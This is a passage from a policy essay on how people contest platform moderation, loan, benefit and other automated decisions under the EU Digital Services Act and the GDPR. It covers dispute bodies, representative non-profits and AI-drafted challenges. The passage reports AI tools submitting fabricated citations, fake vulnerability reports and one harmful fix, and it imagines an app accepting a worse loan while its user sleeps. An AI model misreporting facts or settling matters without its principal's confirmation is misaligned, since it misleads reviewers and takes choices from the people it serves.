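Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. People can complain about removals, reduced visibility, account suspensions and refusals to act on a notice. Software alone may not decide these complaints, so if a program rejected the friend's notice, a person should be involved in the appeal.

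Notifiers can miss out on this by choosing the wrong reporting option. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) describes how Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X separate reports of illegal content from reports that a post breaks the platform's rules. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, found that the option for illegal content often came last in a long list, after legal-sounding categories such as "bullying or harassment". If someone picks one of those categories, the report is handled under the platform's own rules, and the Act's duty to explain the decision and how to challenge it does not apply. Reporting a threat on Facebook took five clicks under the platform's rules and at least 15 as illegal content.

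Organisations that send many notices can also struggle to appeal when platforms send no decision or make it hard to match answers to notices. TikTok acknowledged HateAid's notices only inside the app and without a reference number, so the group could hardly tell which answer belonged to which notice. YouTube did not communicate any decision on almost half of the group's notices in 2024, and on about a third in 2025.

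### Going to an outside dispute body

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the regulator must check, among other things, that the body is impartial and has the necessary expertise, and that certification lasts at most five years. Europe had nine such bodies in May 2026, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the German regulator for the Act.

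The user chooses among the bodies that cover the platform, and the choice can determine the outcome. Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook and five other platforms, checks only whether a platform followed its own rules, so it would not consider whether "benefit cheat" is defamatory. For this reason, HateAid sent the Centre just two cases and took the rest to bodies in Germany, Austria and elsewhere. If the friend believes the post breaks the law, he should choose a body that considers the law too.

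Platforms must cooperate with these bodies in good faith but do not have to carry out their decisions. The Oversight Board's rulings bind Meta, but the Board picks only a small number of the appeals it receives. It accepts appeals from notifiers, which is how the bathroom video reached it. The friend is therefore more likely to get an answer from a dispute body, but more likely to get the post removed if the Board chooses his case and agrees with him.

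### Complaining to a regulator

Article 53 lets users, and bodies they have mandated, complain to the regulator in their own country that a platform has broken the Act. Democracy Reporting International's *From Policy to Practice* explains that regulators check whether platforms handle notices diligently and whether people can find and use the reporting system. The regulator does not decide whether the neighbour's post should stay up, so the friend could complain that Facebook never answered him, but not that its answer was wrong.

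The Bundesnetzagentur's *Activity report 2025* (2026) counts 2,033 complaints under Article 53 in 2025. Most were about poorly explained platform decisions or reporting systems that were hard to use, according to a Bundesnetzagentur summary (2026). Officials passed 255 complaints to regulators in other countries, 237 of them to Ireland, where most of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters. They had to enter each one into a shared system by hand and translate it into English.

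By the end of 2025, the regulator had opened 30 procedures involving platforms based in Germany. Ten ended after the company fixed the problem, and the regulator issued no orders or fines in 2025. A complaint to a regulator can therefore improve how a platform treats future notifiers, but it is a poor way to get a particular post removed.

### What a non-profit must be to represent users

Article 86 lets users authorise an organisation to exercise their rights under the Act on their behalf. According to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the organisation must be non-profit, be properly constituted under the law of a member state, and have statutes whose objectives include a legitimate interest in seeing that platforms comply with the Act. UPU would probably not meet the last requirement unless it amended its statutes. The privacy charity is more likely to meet it but should check the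 wording of its statutes.

Article 86 of the Digital Services Act lets users authorise a qualifying organisation to exercise any of their rights under the Act, including the right to complain to the platform. If Facebook suspended a user's account, for example, a qualifying charity could ask Facebook to reconsider. Article 80(1) of the GDPR is narrower because it leaves out the right to contest a decision with the organisation that made it.

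Platforms must also take the technical and organisational steps needed to give these organisations' complaints priority and decide them without undue delay. This priority applies only to internal complaints. A user's sister or lawyer does not meet the conditions, so their complaints get no priority. They may still be able to appeal with the user's authorisation, because the Act leaves other kinds of representation to national law.

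### What happened when GFF tried to register

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a Berlin non-profit that brings lawsuits to protect civil rights, tested Article 86 in 2024 by asking five platforms how it could register to represent users. Their answers are in GFF's *Complaint against Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, which also names the companies behind X, YouTube, LinkedIn and TikTok.

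Meta had a registration portal and took 14 days to check GFF's statutes. In April, GFF filed complaints on behalf of two suspended Instagram accounts belonging to local branches of the Green Youth and Fridays for Future. Meta replied more than a month later with a request for more information. By then both accounts were working again, but GFF did not attribute this to its complaints. A third party had contacted Meta staff directly about the Green Youth account.

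The other platforms were less prepared:

- X had no registration process. Its appeal form was for users acting for themselves, and it rejected the case number that GFF entered. The address X gives for questions about EU rules sent an automatic reply saying that X would respond in "selected cases".
- YouTube admitted that organisations could not register. It pointed GFF to a form that seemed to be meant for public authorities and trusted flaggers.
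- LinkedIn first replied that nobody could file such complaints, then in June mentioned an appeal process for authorised representatives that its website did not describe.
- TikTok stopped answering after a brief exchange.

YouTube said that a general procedure could attract abusive complaints and that it was unclear how organisations would prove their mandates. GFF replied that an organisation would rarely know enough about a removed post to complain without the author's help. It added that Google, which owns YouTube, lets people ask for intimate images of someone else to be removed from its search results if they tick a box confirming that they have authority to act for that person. GFF suggested that platforms could send the user a case number to pass on to the organisation, or email the user whenever someone complains in their name.

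GFF has the stronger argument. It also claimed that hardly any users would object to a review, which is less certain, because some may not want anyone to look at their post again. But emailing the account holder solves that problem too, and platforms already have the address.

No regulator appears to have published a decision on GFF's complaint. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, Ireland's regulator opened proceedings in November 2025 over how X handles user complaints under Article 20, but nothing public shows that GFF's complaint prompted them.

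### How often appeals succeed

In February 2026 the European Commission reported that users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and that platforms had reversed about 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). The total does not separate authors from notifiers, so it does not show how often people succeed when they appeal over a post about someone else.

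Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026, does separate the two. People and organisations sent the Centre more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. When a platform does not hand over the content within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default, without judging the merits. These default decisions made up 72 percent of the total. Counting them as wins would give users a meaningless success rate of 88 percent, so the table leaves them out of the reversal rates.

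| Dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Post left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Disputes over posts left up come mostly from notifiers, who may be the post's target, a friend, a stranger or an organisation. Notifiers won more often than authors and were far more likely to get a real review, partly because the Centre can follow a link to a post that is still online. Only the platform can show the Centre a post it has removed.

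Account holders fared worst, with more than 4,800 eligible suspensions that the Centre had been unable to examine by the end of March 2026. Some platforms said they could not find the content, sent the text of the user's profile instead, or argued that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21, an argument the Centre rejects. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Even a charity with a valid mandate from the user would face the same obstacle.

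The Centre overturned 70 percent of decisions to leave up alleged hate speech, but only 37 percent of the 79 it reviewed about harassment and bullying. Meta's self-report rule may explain part of the gap, since a stranger who disputes a decision under that rule will lose even when the post is cruel.

### Why people who appeal are not typical

As with appeals against insurers, these rates do not measure how often platforms get things wrong overall, because people tend not to pursue an appeal if they have a weak case, have little time, or have never heard of a dispute body, even when their case is strong.

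In May 2025 the dispute bodies complained of low visibility and limited uptake (Tar, 2025, *EU dispute resolution bodies press regulators to raise awareness of users' rights*). Appeals Centre Europe still reports that platforms do too little to tell users about dispute bodies. TikTok said in August 2025 that it expected to improve its notices by the end of the year, but it had not answered a reminder sent in December.

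A few busy organisations can also shift the figures. Three of them, digiQ from Slovakia, the "Never Again" Association from Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global from Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 disputes over posts left up that the Centre was able to review. These groups are probably part of the reason Belgium had the most eligible disputes per person in the EU and Slovakia came fifth, so Belgium's ranking does not mean that Belgians see more abuse than the Dutch.

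### Do organisations bring better appeals?

The priority in Article 86 makes most sense if organisations send platforms well-prepared cases, but the Centre's figures give no sign that organisations win more often than individuals who complain about the same kind of post. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68 percent of the three groups' reviewed disputes, compared with 63 percent of all disputes over posts left up. But the groups concentrate on hate speech, and the Centre overturned 70 percent of all decisions to leave up alleged hate speech, whoever complained.

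HateAid ran a stricter test of expert preparation. Between April 2024 and July 2025 it reported 301 posts to five platforms, after qualified lawyers had found each one very likely to be illegal. Platforms removed 44 percent after the first notice in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. Internal complaints against refusals succeeded in 24 percent of cases in 2024 but only 7.2 percent in 2025, when none succeeded on Instagram. Going to a dispute body led to removal in 34 percent of cases. After every available step, 57 percent of the posts had been removed.

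HateAid says its results are not representative, and its own lawyers, who may sometimes have been too confident, decided what counted as illegal. But they applied the same standard in both years, so their judgment does not easily explain the steep fall in successful complaints. Meta relaxed its rules on hateful content in January 2025, which should not have changed how it treated illegal posts. HateAid found that in 2025 Meta left up posts comparable to ones it had removed the year before.

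Good preparation, or even a win, therefore achieves little if the platform gives it little weight. Appeals Centre Europe had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' disputes and knew of only a handful that they had carried out. Platforms rejected the rest or did not respond. In March 2026 another non-profit, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The Centre agreed with Vigilia Tech in all 20 cases it had reviewed, but several of the posts stayed up.

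Organisations contribute more by finding patterns. The Centre overturned 84 percent of the decisions digiQ disputed, mostly about hate speech in Slovak that platforms' filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. This suggests that moderation in Slovak works badly. The Centre sent examples from all three groups to the European Commission and the board of national regulators for their report on systemic risks.

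### Which groups can afford to take part

Appealing to the Centre is free, but someone still has to find the posts, check them against the rules and follow up each case. HateAid needed lawyers, a second check on every post and a foundation grant to deal with 301 posts in about 15 months.

*Who speaks and who is heard?*, by Correia de Carvalho and Griffin, examines which groups manage to influence how the Digital Services Act works. The DSA Observatory, a research project on the Act, published the study in February 2026. The researchers held a workshop in Paris with 14 people from campaign groups, research, journalism and a content moderators' union, and conducted 21 interviews, a few of them with workshop participants. The study covers the duty of the largest platforms to manage risks to society, not individual appeals. The sample is small, but the obstacles the study describes would affect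 appeals as well.

Participants mentioned money most often. Most organisations in the field depend on private funders, who influence which topics they work on. One participant said that colleagues had stopped dealing with platforms because they had no impact to report to their funders. Organisations would have the same problem with dispute decisions that platforms ignore.

Participants also said that organisations need time, legal knowledge, English and contacts in Brussels. An interviewee who coordinates a network of grassroots organisations used a French expression meaning that the entry ticket costs too much. Another recalled an open letter from about 19 Romanian organisations on how regulators had enforced the Act around the country's elections, and recognised none of the names.

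Participants found complaints to regulators under Article 53 more accessible than lawsuits. One digital-rights group thought these complaints had probably been its most successful tactic, because they led to small but concrete changes at the platforms. But regulators have wide discretion over what to pursue. Several participants said the European Commission preferred large-scale statistics to individual accounts, which puts groups that mainly collect people's experiences at a disadvantage.

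The Centre can handle content in most EU languages, but people have to fill in its forms in Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish or Spanish. A Slovak or Romanian group therefore has to work in a foreign language to dispute a decision about a post in its own language. digiQ's success suggests that platforms' filters may be weakest in smaller languages, which may also have fewer organisations to catch the mistakes.

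Letting more organisations appeal will not help people for whom no organisation works. Regulators could pay for translation and fund groups that work closely with the people affected, as Correia de Carvalho and Griffin recommend for groups that document harm on platforms. Platforms could help more cheaply. If Facebook sent a reference number, a link to the complaint form and a list of dispute bodies with every decision, Mr Capone's friend could appeal without help.

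## Should software be allowed to file challenges?

A program could draft as many notices in an afternoon as HateAid's lawyers pursued in 15 months, and it could draft appeals against loan refusals or repayment orders just as quickly. How acceptable this is depends on what a person still does before each challenge is sent.

Suppose Mr Capone pastes the lender's refusal into a chatbot, which drafts a letter saying that his record is out of date. He reads the letter, attaches a payslip and sends it. He is responsible for what it says, just as he would be if his friend had drafted it. If he instead signs up to an app that writes to the lender in his name, the company behind the app is his representative. It is responsible to him for staying within the authority he gave it, and to the lender for any false statements its software adds. A company could also run a program that looks for errors and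 reports whatever it finds. If the program has no client and nobody reads each report, only the company can be held responsible for the result.

Software cannot pay compensation or lose a licence. In the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, Professor Beduschi argues that AI agents "remain tools" under the GDPR, deployed by people or organisations. Beduschi also warns that agents may choose their own methods, which makes it harder to tell who is accountable. The simplest solution is to hold whoever runs the software responsible for every challenge it files, including ones they did not foresee.

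### Letters that a person sends

American patients already use software to draft appeals against their insurers. Insurers on the federal marketplace denied 20 percent of claims in 2023, but few people appeal, according to Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025). Free software from Counterforce Health, a North Carolina non-profit, analyses the denial letter and the patient's policy and drafts an appeal, according to POZ's *AI vs. AI*. Each letter costs a few cents to generate, according to CityView's *Counterforce Health, an NC-based company, uses AI to fight health insurance denials*. At that price, it can make sense to appeal even over a small bill.

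Complaint bodies have to read what such tools produce. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between UK consumers and financial firms, estimated from a small early sample that AI had contributed to up to 35 percent of the responses to its initial assessments. It says AI can help people who struggle to express themselves in writing or face a language barrier. But it also gets long, incoherent submissions that cite laws and past decisions that do not exist. In some types of cases, people who rely heavily on AI become more entrenched and take more disputes to a final decision.

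Other bodies report similar problems. iAfrica reports that South Africa's National Financial Ombuds Scheme receives complaints of 150 or 200 pages, full of legislation and case law that is often wrong. Capital Brief reports in *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* that Australia's financial complaints authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 percent from a year earlier, and that some of those written with AI used legal arguments that do not apply in Australia.

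AI can also increase the number of complaints without writing them, by telling people where to complain. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 in 2025, up 54 percent, partly because AI tools had suggested the office to people looking for help (Law Society of Ireland, *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman*, 2026). The Ombudsman's inquiries rose by 19 percent, which suggests that at least some of the new complaints deserved attention.

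It is unclear how much of the growth is due to AI. In *New ICO guidance* (2026), mySociety welcomes AI making it easier to contact public bodies, but notes that nobody has settled whether AI caused the recent rise in freedom-of-information requests. mySociety runs a website for making such requests, so it has an interest in keeping them easy.

Most of these bodies have not tried to keep AI out. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints information for agencies* (2026) tells officials that AI use does not matter if they can understand the problem. If they cannot, they should ask the complainant to explain it in their own words, by phone if necessary. This is sensible for a 150-page complaint, because a short call can reveal what the person wants. It also protects people whose chatbot has turned a simple grievance into a legal claim they don't understand.

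### Companies that file for their users

Unlike Counterforce, the US company Claimable sends appeals as well as writing them. It charges $50 a case. To prevent invented citations, its developers restrict the software to a fixed collection of medical studies, insurance law, past appeals and clinical policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. As a result, it covers only 28 conditions and 90 treatments. Bloomberg's *Mark Cuban-Backed Startup Uses AI to Fight Denied Health Claims* (2026) describes Bryan Kopsick, a golf caddy with Crohn's disease whose new insurer wanted him to try cheaper alternatives to a drug he had taken since he was 12. The drug costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, so Claimable's fee is very small by comparison.

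About three in four Claimable users see their denial reversed, PYMNTS reports, citing Bloomberg. About four in five appeals to Medicare Advantage insurers also succeed at least in part. The two groups of patients differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the software writes better appeals than doctors and patients do. The software probably helps mainly by getting people to appeal who would otherwise have given up.

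A company that files for patients also decides who sees their medical details. Claimable sometimes copies its letters to executives, politicians and journalists, according to *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026) on Awesome Capital, a blog that reposts news. That may put useful pressure on an insurer, but a patient who agreed to an appeal may not have agreed to tell a reporter about their illness. The patient's mandate should name every recipient outside the insurer.

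Data requests provide better evidence of what happens when one organisation files on a large scale. In its 2021 trial, Consumer Reports had to persuade reluctant companies to deal with it. It now runs an app called Permission Slip that acts as an authorised agent under California law. *Comments of Consumer Reports* (Schwartz and Brookman, 2026) says the app has helped people submit more than 2 million requests. Some businesses still refuse to communicate with the app and reply only to the consumer. Others send updates that don't identify the request, so Consumer Reports can't tell whether a company has ignored someone or already answered them. Schwartz and Brookman want California to make businesses copy the agent in on their replies.

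NAI (2026), an association of digital advertising companies, also complained to California's privacy regulator that some agents send names, home addresses, dates of birth and photographs of identity documents to companies that hold only device or cookie numbers. Those companies cannot match the details to anyone, so these agents expose their clients' information needlessly. NAI wants agents to send only what the recipient needs and to tell clients beforehand which businesses they will contact. Its members would benefit from processing fewer requests, but both proposals would also protect the agents' clients.

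NAI also points out that an agent in California must disclose all material facts to its client. This duty makes the company answerable to the client even when software did the work. Oregon's justice department has already warned agents not to overstate what they can do, because some offered to have data deleted although Oregon law only lets them submit opt-outs.

Paid representatives have a stronger motive to file poor challenges, because they usually handle many cases and share in any winnings. The Financial Ombudsman Service has sent out provisional decisions of six to eight pages and received replies of about 200 pages containing multiple inaccuracies. The firms that wrote these replies may take up to 30 percent of what the client wins. The Ombudsman passes evidence of poor conduct by claims companies and law firms to their regulators, which can discipline them, but it cannot do much about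 an anonymous program.

Both sides of the first exchange may soon be automated. The Ombudsman has asked the UK's financial regulator to clarify its expectations about records and access to staff when a consumer's AI agent deals directly with a firm's chatbot. Suppose Mr Capone's app accepts a smaller loan at a higher rate from the lender's chatbot while he is asleep. Mr Capone has then made no choice, and the lender has provided no human review. The app could safely gather documents and meet deadlines by itself, but he should have to confirm any step that settles or drops the challenge. Counterforce told CityView that it wanted its telephone assistant to be extremely accurate before people relied on it to call insurers for them.

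### What copyright notices show

Copyright owners in the United States have used software to report online material for well over a decade, and these reports far outnumber appeals. Under section 512 of the Copyright Act, a hosting service stays protected from liability for users' uploads if it promptly removes material after a proper notice. The notice must identify the work and the material, and state that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. It must also state that its contents are accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender is authorised to act for the copyright owner.

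The sender therefore swears to having authority, but not to being right about the infringement. A sender who wrongly claims copyright infringement owes damages only if they knew the claim was false. A company that never reads the notices its program sends will rarely know that one is false, so the rule gives it little reason to read them.

Google's search service received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined how reliable such requests were. It used interviews with copyright owners and online services about their practices, and a random sample from more than 108 million requests made over six months, mostly sent to Google's web search by automated systems. It also examined notices sent to Google's image search,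 which came mainly from individuals and small businesses.

| | Mostly automated notices (web search) | Mostly individuals and small businesses (image search) |
|---|---|---|
| Notices of questionable validity | 28% | 72%, or 36.8% without one prolific sender |
| Most common problem | The notice misidentified the work | The legal claim was weak |

About one in 25 of the web-search requests targeted material that was plainly not the work the sender had named. But Karaganis told TorrentFreak, for *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, that human senders were "even worse on average" than software. He thinks the problem with automation is that it produces too many notices for anyone to review properly. If 28 percent of the 345 million requests in 2014 were questionable, nearly 100 million were.

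Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that Google helped pay for the research and that the sample consisted mainly of notices to Google. The figures may therefore not apply to other services, and "questionable" notices are not necessarily wrong. The figures are also more than ten years old, and recognition software has improved greatly since. But the weakness in the law remains, because the sender swears only to having authority.

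### Why curl's reports got better and its workload got worse

The curl project is a more recent example of what happens when the software improves. A small team maintains curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, started paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. The programme paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, according to *The pressure* and earlier posts by Stenberg.

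For years, more than 15 percent of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent, as people asked chatbots to find a flaw and forwarded whatever came back. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report that attributed a flaw to a function that did not exist and included a faked test session. Stenberg admitted that he had wasted far too much time on it.

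Brockmeier writes that the project tried several defences. It asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. It banned people who sent worthless AI reports, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked only to some degree. Stenberg therefore ended the payments on 31 January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive.

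Within weeks, the reports got much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the confirmed rate back at 15 to 16 percent, although nearly every report now involved AI. Posting as bagder, he attributed the improvement to the tools rather than the end of the payments: "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In *ignore the slop* (2026), he wrote that worthless reports had practically disappeared by October.

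The maintainers are nevertheless worse off. During one stretch in October they received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, and each one takes hours or days to deal with. Higher-quality reports take more time, according to the slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Maintainers can discard a fabricated report once someone spots the fabrication, but they have to check a plausible one carefully. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that since 26 October the project has handled less serious flaws in public so that more people can help.

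A maintainer has also invited automated reports by enrolling curl in a free scanning service from the AI company Anthropic. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that on 5 November the service sent a single email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed only five of them. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Nearly all the findings were useful, but a human reader at Anthropic might have caught the one with the harmful advice.

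### When cheaper challenges help

Software makes both justified and unjustified challenges easier to file. Suppose Naboo sends out 10,000 repayment orders, 1,000 of them wrong. Without software, 100 people appeal, and 50 of them are right. If a program appeals against every order, the office has to review all 10,000 to correct the 1,000 errors. If a program checks payslips first and appeals in only 1,200 cases, the office can correct 900 errors with about an eighth of the work.

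| | Appeals | Errors corrected | Appeals per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Program that appeals against everything | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Program that checks first | 1,200 | 900 | 1.3 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why it is a mistake to judge software by the volume of appeals alone. The careful program sends the office twelve times as many appeals as before, and a much higher proportion are right. If the office objected to the increase, the underlying problem would be its own errors.

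The comparison with curl doesn't hold here, because curl's maintainers don't owe strangers a procedure for handling their reports, and many of the flaws they fix would never have hurt anyone. Naboo's benefit office made the wrong decisions itself, can hire staff to correct them, and can often fix the cause. If 900 people sent accurate objections to a rule like Australia's division by 26, the office could change the rule once and recalculate every debt.

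Even if software filed only accurate challenges, the office would need time to hear them, and people with urgent cases might wait behind hundreds of smaller ones. An accurate challenge deserves a hearing, but its accuracy does not determine how soon the office should hear it.

### A ban, a named person or a good record?

A ban on challenges that software wrote or sent would be the simplest rule, but curl's experience suggests that it would mainly catch honest people, since dishonest submitters denied using AI. It would also hurt claimants with poor literacy or little command of the language, who gain most from drafting tools, and it would reject accurate challenges. Stenberg refuses to ignore reports just because AI helped to find them, since the flaws would still endanger curl's users. Similarly, a wrong repayment order harms the claimant whether or not AI helped to find the mistake.

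A milder rule would require people to disclose that they used AI. Greg Tsuman, a former president of a UK letting agents' association, wants the Property Ombudsman to require this of tenants and other complainants, because AI lets them quickly write detailed but often inaccurate complaints (Property Investor Today's *Warning of spike in complex AI complaints* (2026)). The Ombudsman has refused, even though complaints were up by more than 50 percent on the year before. Lesley Horton of the Ombudsman said that legitimate complaints should not face unnecessary barriers (The Negotiator's *Consumers won't have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*). Horton is right, because a caseworker can't judge from a label whether a complaint is accurate, and could easily take a labelled complaint less seriously.

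It is more useful to know who is answerable for a challenge than whether software helped write it. The UK's freedom-of-information law takes this approach. ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, which is guidance for public authorities, states that using AI to help write a request does not make it invalid. But the requester must give a real name and an address for correspondence. ICO's *Can requesters use AI to generate valid FOI requests?* adds that a false name makes a request invalid, while using technology to send many at once does not. An authority can then ask the requester what they meant, and can deal with someone who abuses the system.

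Requiring names is a problem, however, for people who fear retaliation. In September 2025, the Australian government introduced a bill that would have banned anonymous freedom-of-information requests. Ministers blamed AI bots, but departments could not give a Senate inquiry any evidence of them, according to The Nightly's *Labor's blame of 'AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs' for FOI attack*. The government later withdrew the bill for lack of support, SBS reports. The problem is small for most challenges to decisions, since the benefit office already knows who Mr Capone is. The app should give his name, the name of the company that runs it, and a way to reach a person there.

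The remaining option is to give more access to reporters with a record of accuracy, as the EU does with trusted flaggers. It suits programs that report without a client, such as Anthropic's scanner, because the recipient has nobody to ask about each report. Tying access to accuracy also gives operators a reason to check their programs' output, which copyright law does not. But the threshold must suit the subject. Even in good years, only about one in six reports curl received described a vulnerability, so requiring most reports to be right would have excluded a process that found 87 real flaws.

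An independent body, such as a court or a certified dispute body, should also decide a sample of the disputed cases to measure how accurate a challenger is. Otherwise, an organisation that rejects good challenges could use its own rejections to silence the challenger. Platforms rejected most of HateAid's complaints, although lawyers had vetted every post, so HateAid would have looked unreliable if the platforms had measured accuracy by their own decisions.

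Operators with a good record should get faster handling or permission to send reports in bulk. A challenge that the affected person supports should be heard even without a record, because Mr Capone may contest only one decision in his life and will never have a record. A good record should not let a program open his case without asking him. If a program with an excellent record finds that his order is probably wrong, its operator should tell him, or report the pattern to the benefit office without naming anyone.

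## How can flooding and harassment be limited without shutting out good challenges?

When more people may contest decisions, reviewers have more to read, and some challengers will want to cause trouble. Flooding means sending more challenges than reviewers can handle properly, and it can happen without bad intent. Harassment means using challenges to hurt someone, and a single false report may be enough if it makes the person lose their account. The two problems need different measures, because a limit on numbers does not stop someone who files one malicious report, and screening for bad motives does not reduce the load from honest challengers.

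### When does a large number of challenges become abuse?

Article 57(4) of the GDPR lets regulators charge a fee or refuse to act when requests are manifestly unfounded or excessive. Austria's data-protection authority relied on it in April 2020 when it refused to handle a complaint from a man the courts call F R. He had been asking companies he had dealt with to show him or erase the data they held about him, and complaining to the authority if they did not answer within a month. He filed 77 complaints in about 20 months, often only a few days after the deadline had passed, and regularly telephoned the authority about further cases.

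In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (C-416/23, 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator cannot treat complaints as excessive just because there are many of them. It must also show that the person had an abusive intention. The Court pointed out that someone may complain often because many companies have ignored their requests, so a fixed maximum could punish them for those companies' failures. Abuse is more likely if a person complains about many companies they have no connection with, and the content of the complaints suggests they want to paralyse the regulator.

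The authority had also argued that F R was using up scarce staff at the expense of other complainants. The Court rejected this too, because EU countries must give their regulators enough resources to handle every complaint. That rightly makes funding the state's responsibility, but it does not shorten anyone's wait until the money arrives. According to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025), the authority often takes three years or more over cases it should decide in six months, although its staff has grown from 43 to 60 since 2020. noyb files many complaints itself, so it has an interest here.

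Later in January 2025 Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, agreed in *Ra 2023/04/0002* (2025) that the authority had not proved abuse by F R. But it set aside the lower court's judgment in his favour because that court should have investigated his motives itself. It would be abusive, for example, to deal with a company only in order to use data-protection rights against it, or to file many complaints mainly for reasons unrelated to those rights.

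### Can a first request be abusive?

A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany. Thirteen days later he asked to see the data it held about him. The optician refused, citing reports that he systematically signed up for companies' newsletters, requested his data and then demanded compensation. He claimed at least 1,000 euros from the optician, according to the Court of Justice's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026).

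In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (March 2026), the Court held that even a person's first request can be excessive. The company must prove that the person made the request to create the conditions for a claim, not to check how it used their data. A court can consider whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so, how soon afterwards they made the request and how they behaved otherwise. The local court in Arnsberg still had to decide whether TC's request was abusive.

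Companies cannot use the ruling to reject requests whenever they like. According to *CJEU*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, public reports about someone's earlier claims may count as evidence but are not enough alone. A company that refuses a genuine request also risks having to pay damages. The commentary mentions a parallel case in Augsburg that involved 66 instances of the same pattern within a year and claims totaling about 160,000 euros.

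Article 12(5) of the GDPR, which includes a rule on excessive requests, covers all the rights in Articles 15 to 22, including the right to contest an automated decision. Mr Capone's lender could therefore try to dismiss his request for human review as abusive. It would probably fail, since he applied because he wanted a loan and has a payslip showing that the record was wrong.

A researcher might have more difficulty under the Austrian test. Suppose she applies for twenty loans she does not want, to find out whether the lender's software treats foreigners worse, and then asks for her data. The test would count against her because she created the relationship only to use her rights, even though her requests might expose a fault that affects thousands of people.

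### Could campaigning count as abuse?

In *Austria* (2025), the Austrian law firm Schoenherr argues for applying the test more widely. It lists publicity and hostility among the improper motives that the Austrian judges named, and argues that wanting to act against a particular company, industry or common practice should count too. On this view, someone who complains to strengthen data protection in general is not exercising their own rights.

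A campaigning aim cannot by itself make a representative body's challenges abusive, because Article 80 of the GDPR requires the non-profit bodies that represent people to have public-interest objectives. A challenge can also have two motives behind it, as when Mr Capone wants the loan and the charity representing him wants to change the lender's practice. The Austrian court asked whether a person would have filed the complaints without the improper motive, and Mr Capone clearly would have.

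The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR raise the same problem. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they would let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objects that this would weaken an important means of uncovering discrimination and unlawful profiling. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights as workers (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). A company could argue that those drivers were trying to protect their jobs rather than their data.

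According to Addleshaw Goddard, an official opinion on the proposal recommends tying refusals to abusive intention instead. That would be closer to the Court's rulings and would protect the drivers. The member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the changes were not yet law in November.

### False reports that silence people

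In mass reporting, a group sends a platform many false reports about a person to get their posts removed or their account closed. If this works, that person has to contest a decision that strangers brought about.

In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that reported activists and other government critics. Its members filed hundreds and in some cases thousands of complaints against their targets, and some posed as a target and then reported the genuine account as fake. In April 2022 Meta removed about 200 accounts run from Russia that had falsely accused people, mostly in Ukraine and Russia, of violations such as hate speech and bullying.

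These cases partly justify Meta's fear that people would abuse a right to report for others. But both networks used the reporting tools that every user has, so denying sisters and friends connected accounts would not have stopped either network. The cases are also weak evidence of how often mass reporting works, because Meta described the networks it caught but not how many of their targets lost posts or accounts.

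Mass reporting is most dangerous when the number of reports influences the result, as when software hides a post after enough people complain. If a reviewer instead reads the post once and applies the rules, additional reports don't change the result.

### Credit-repair firms in the United States

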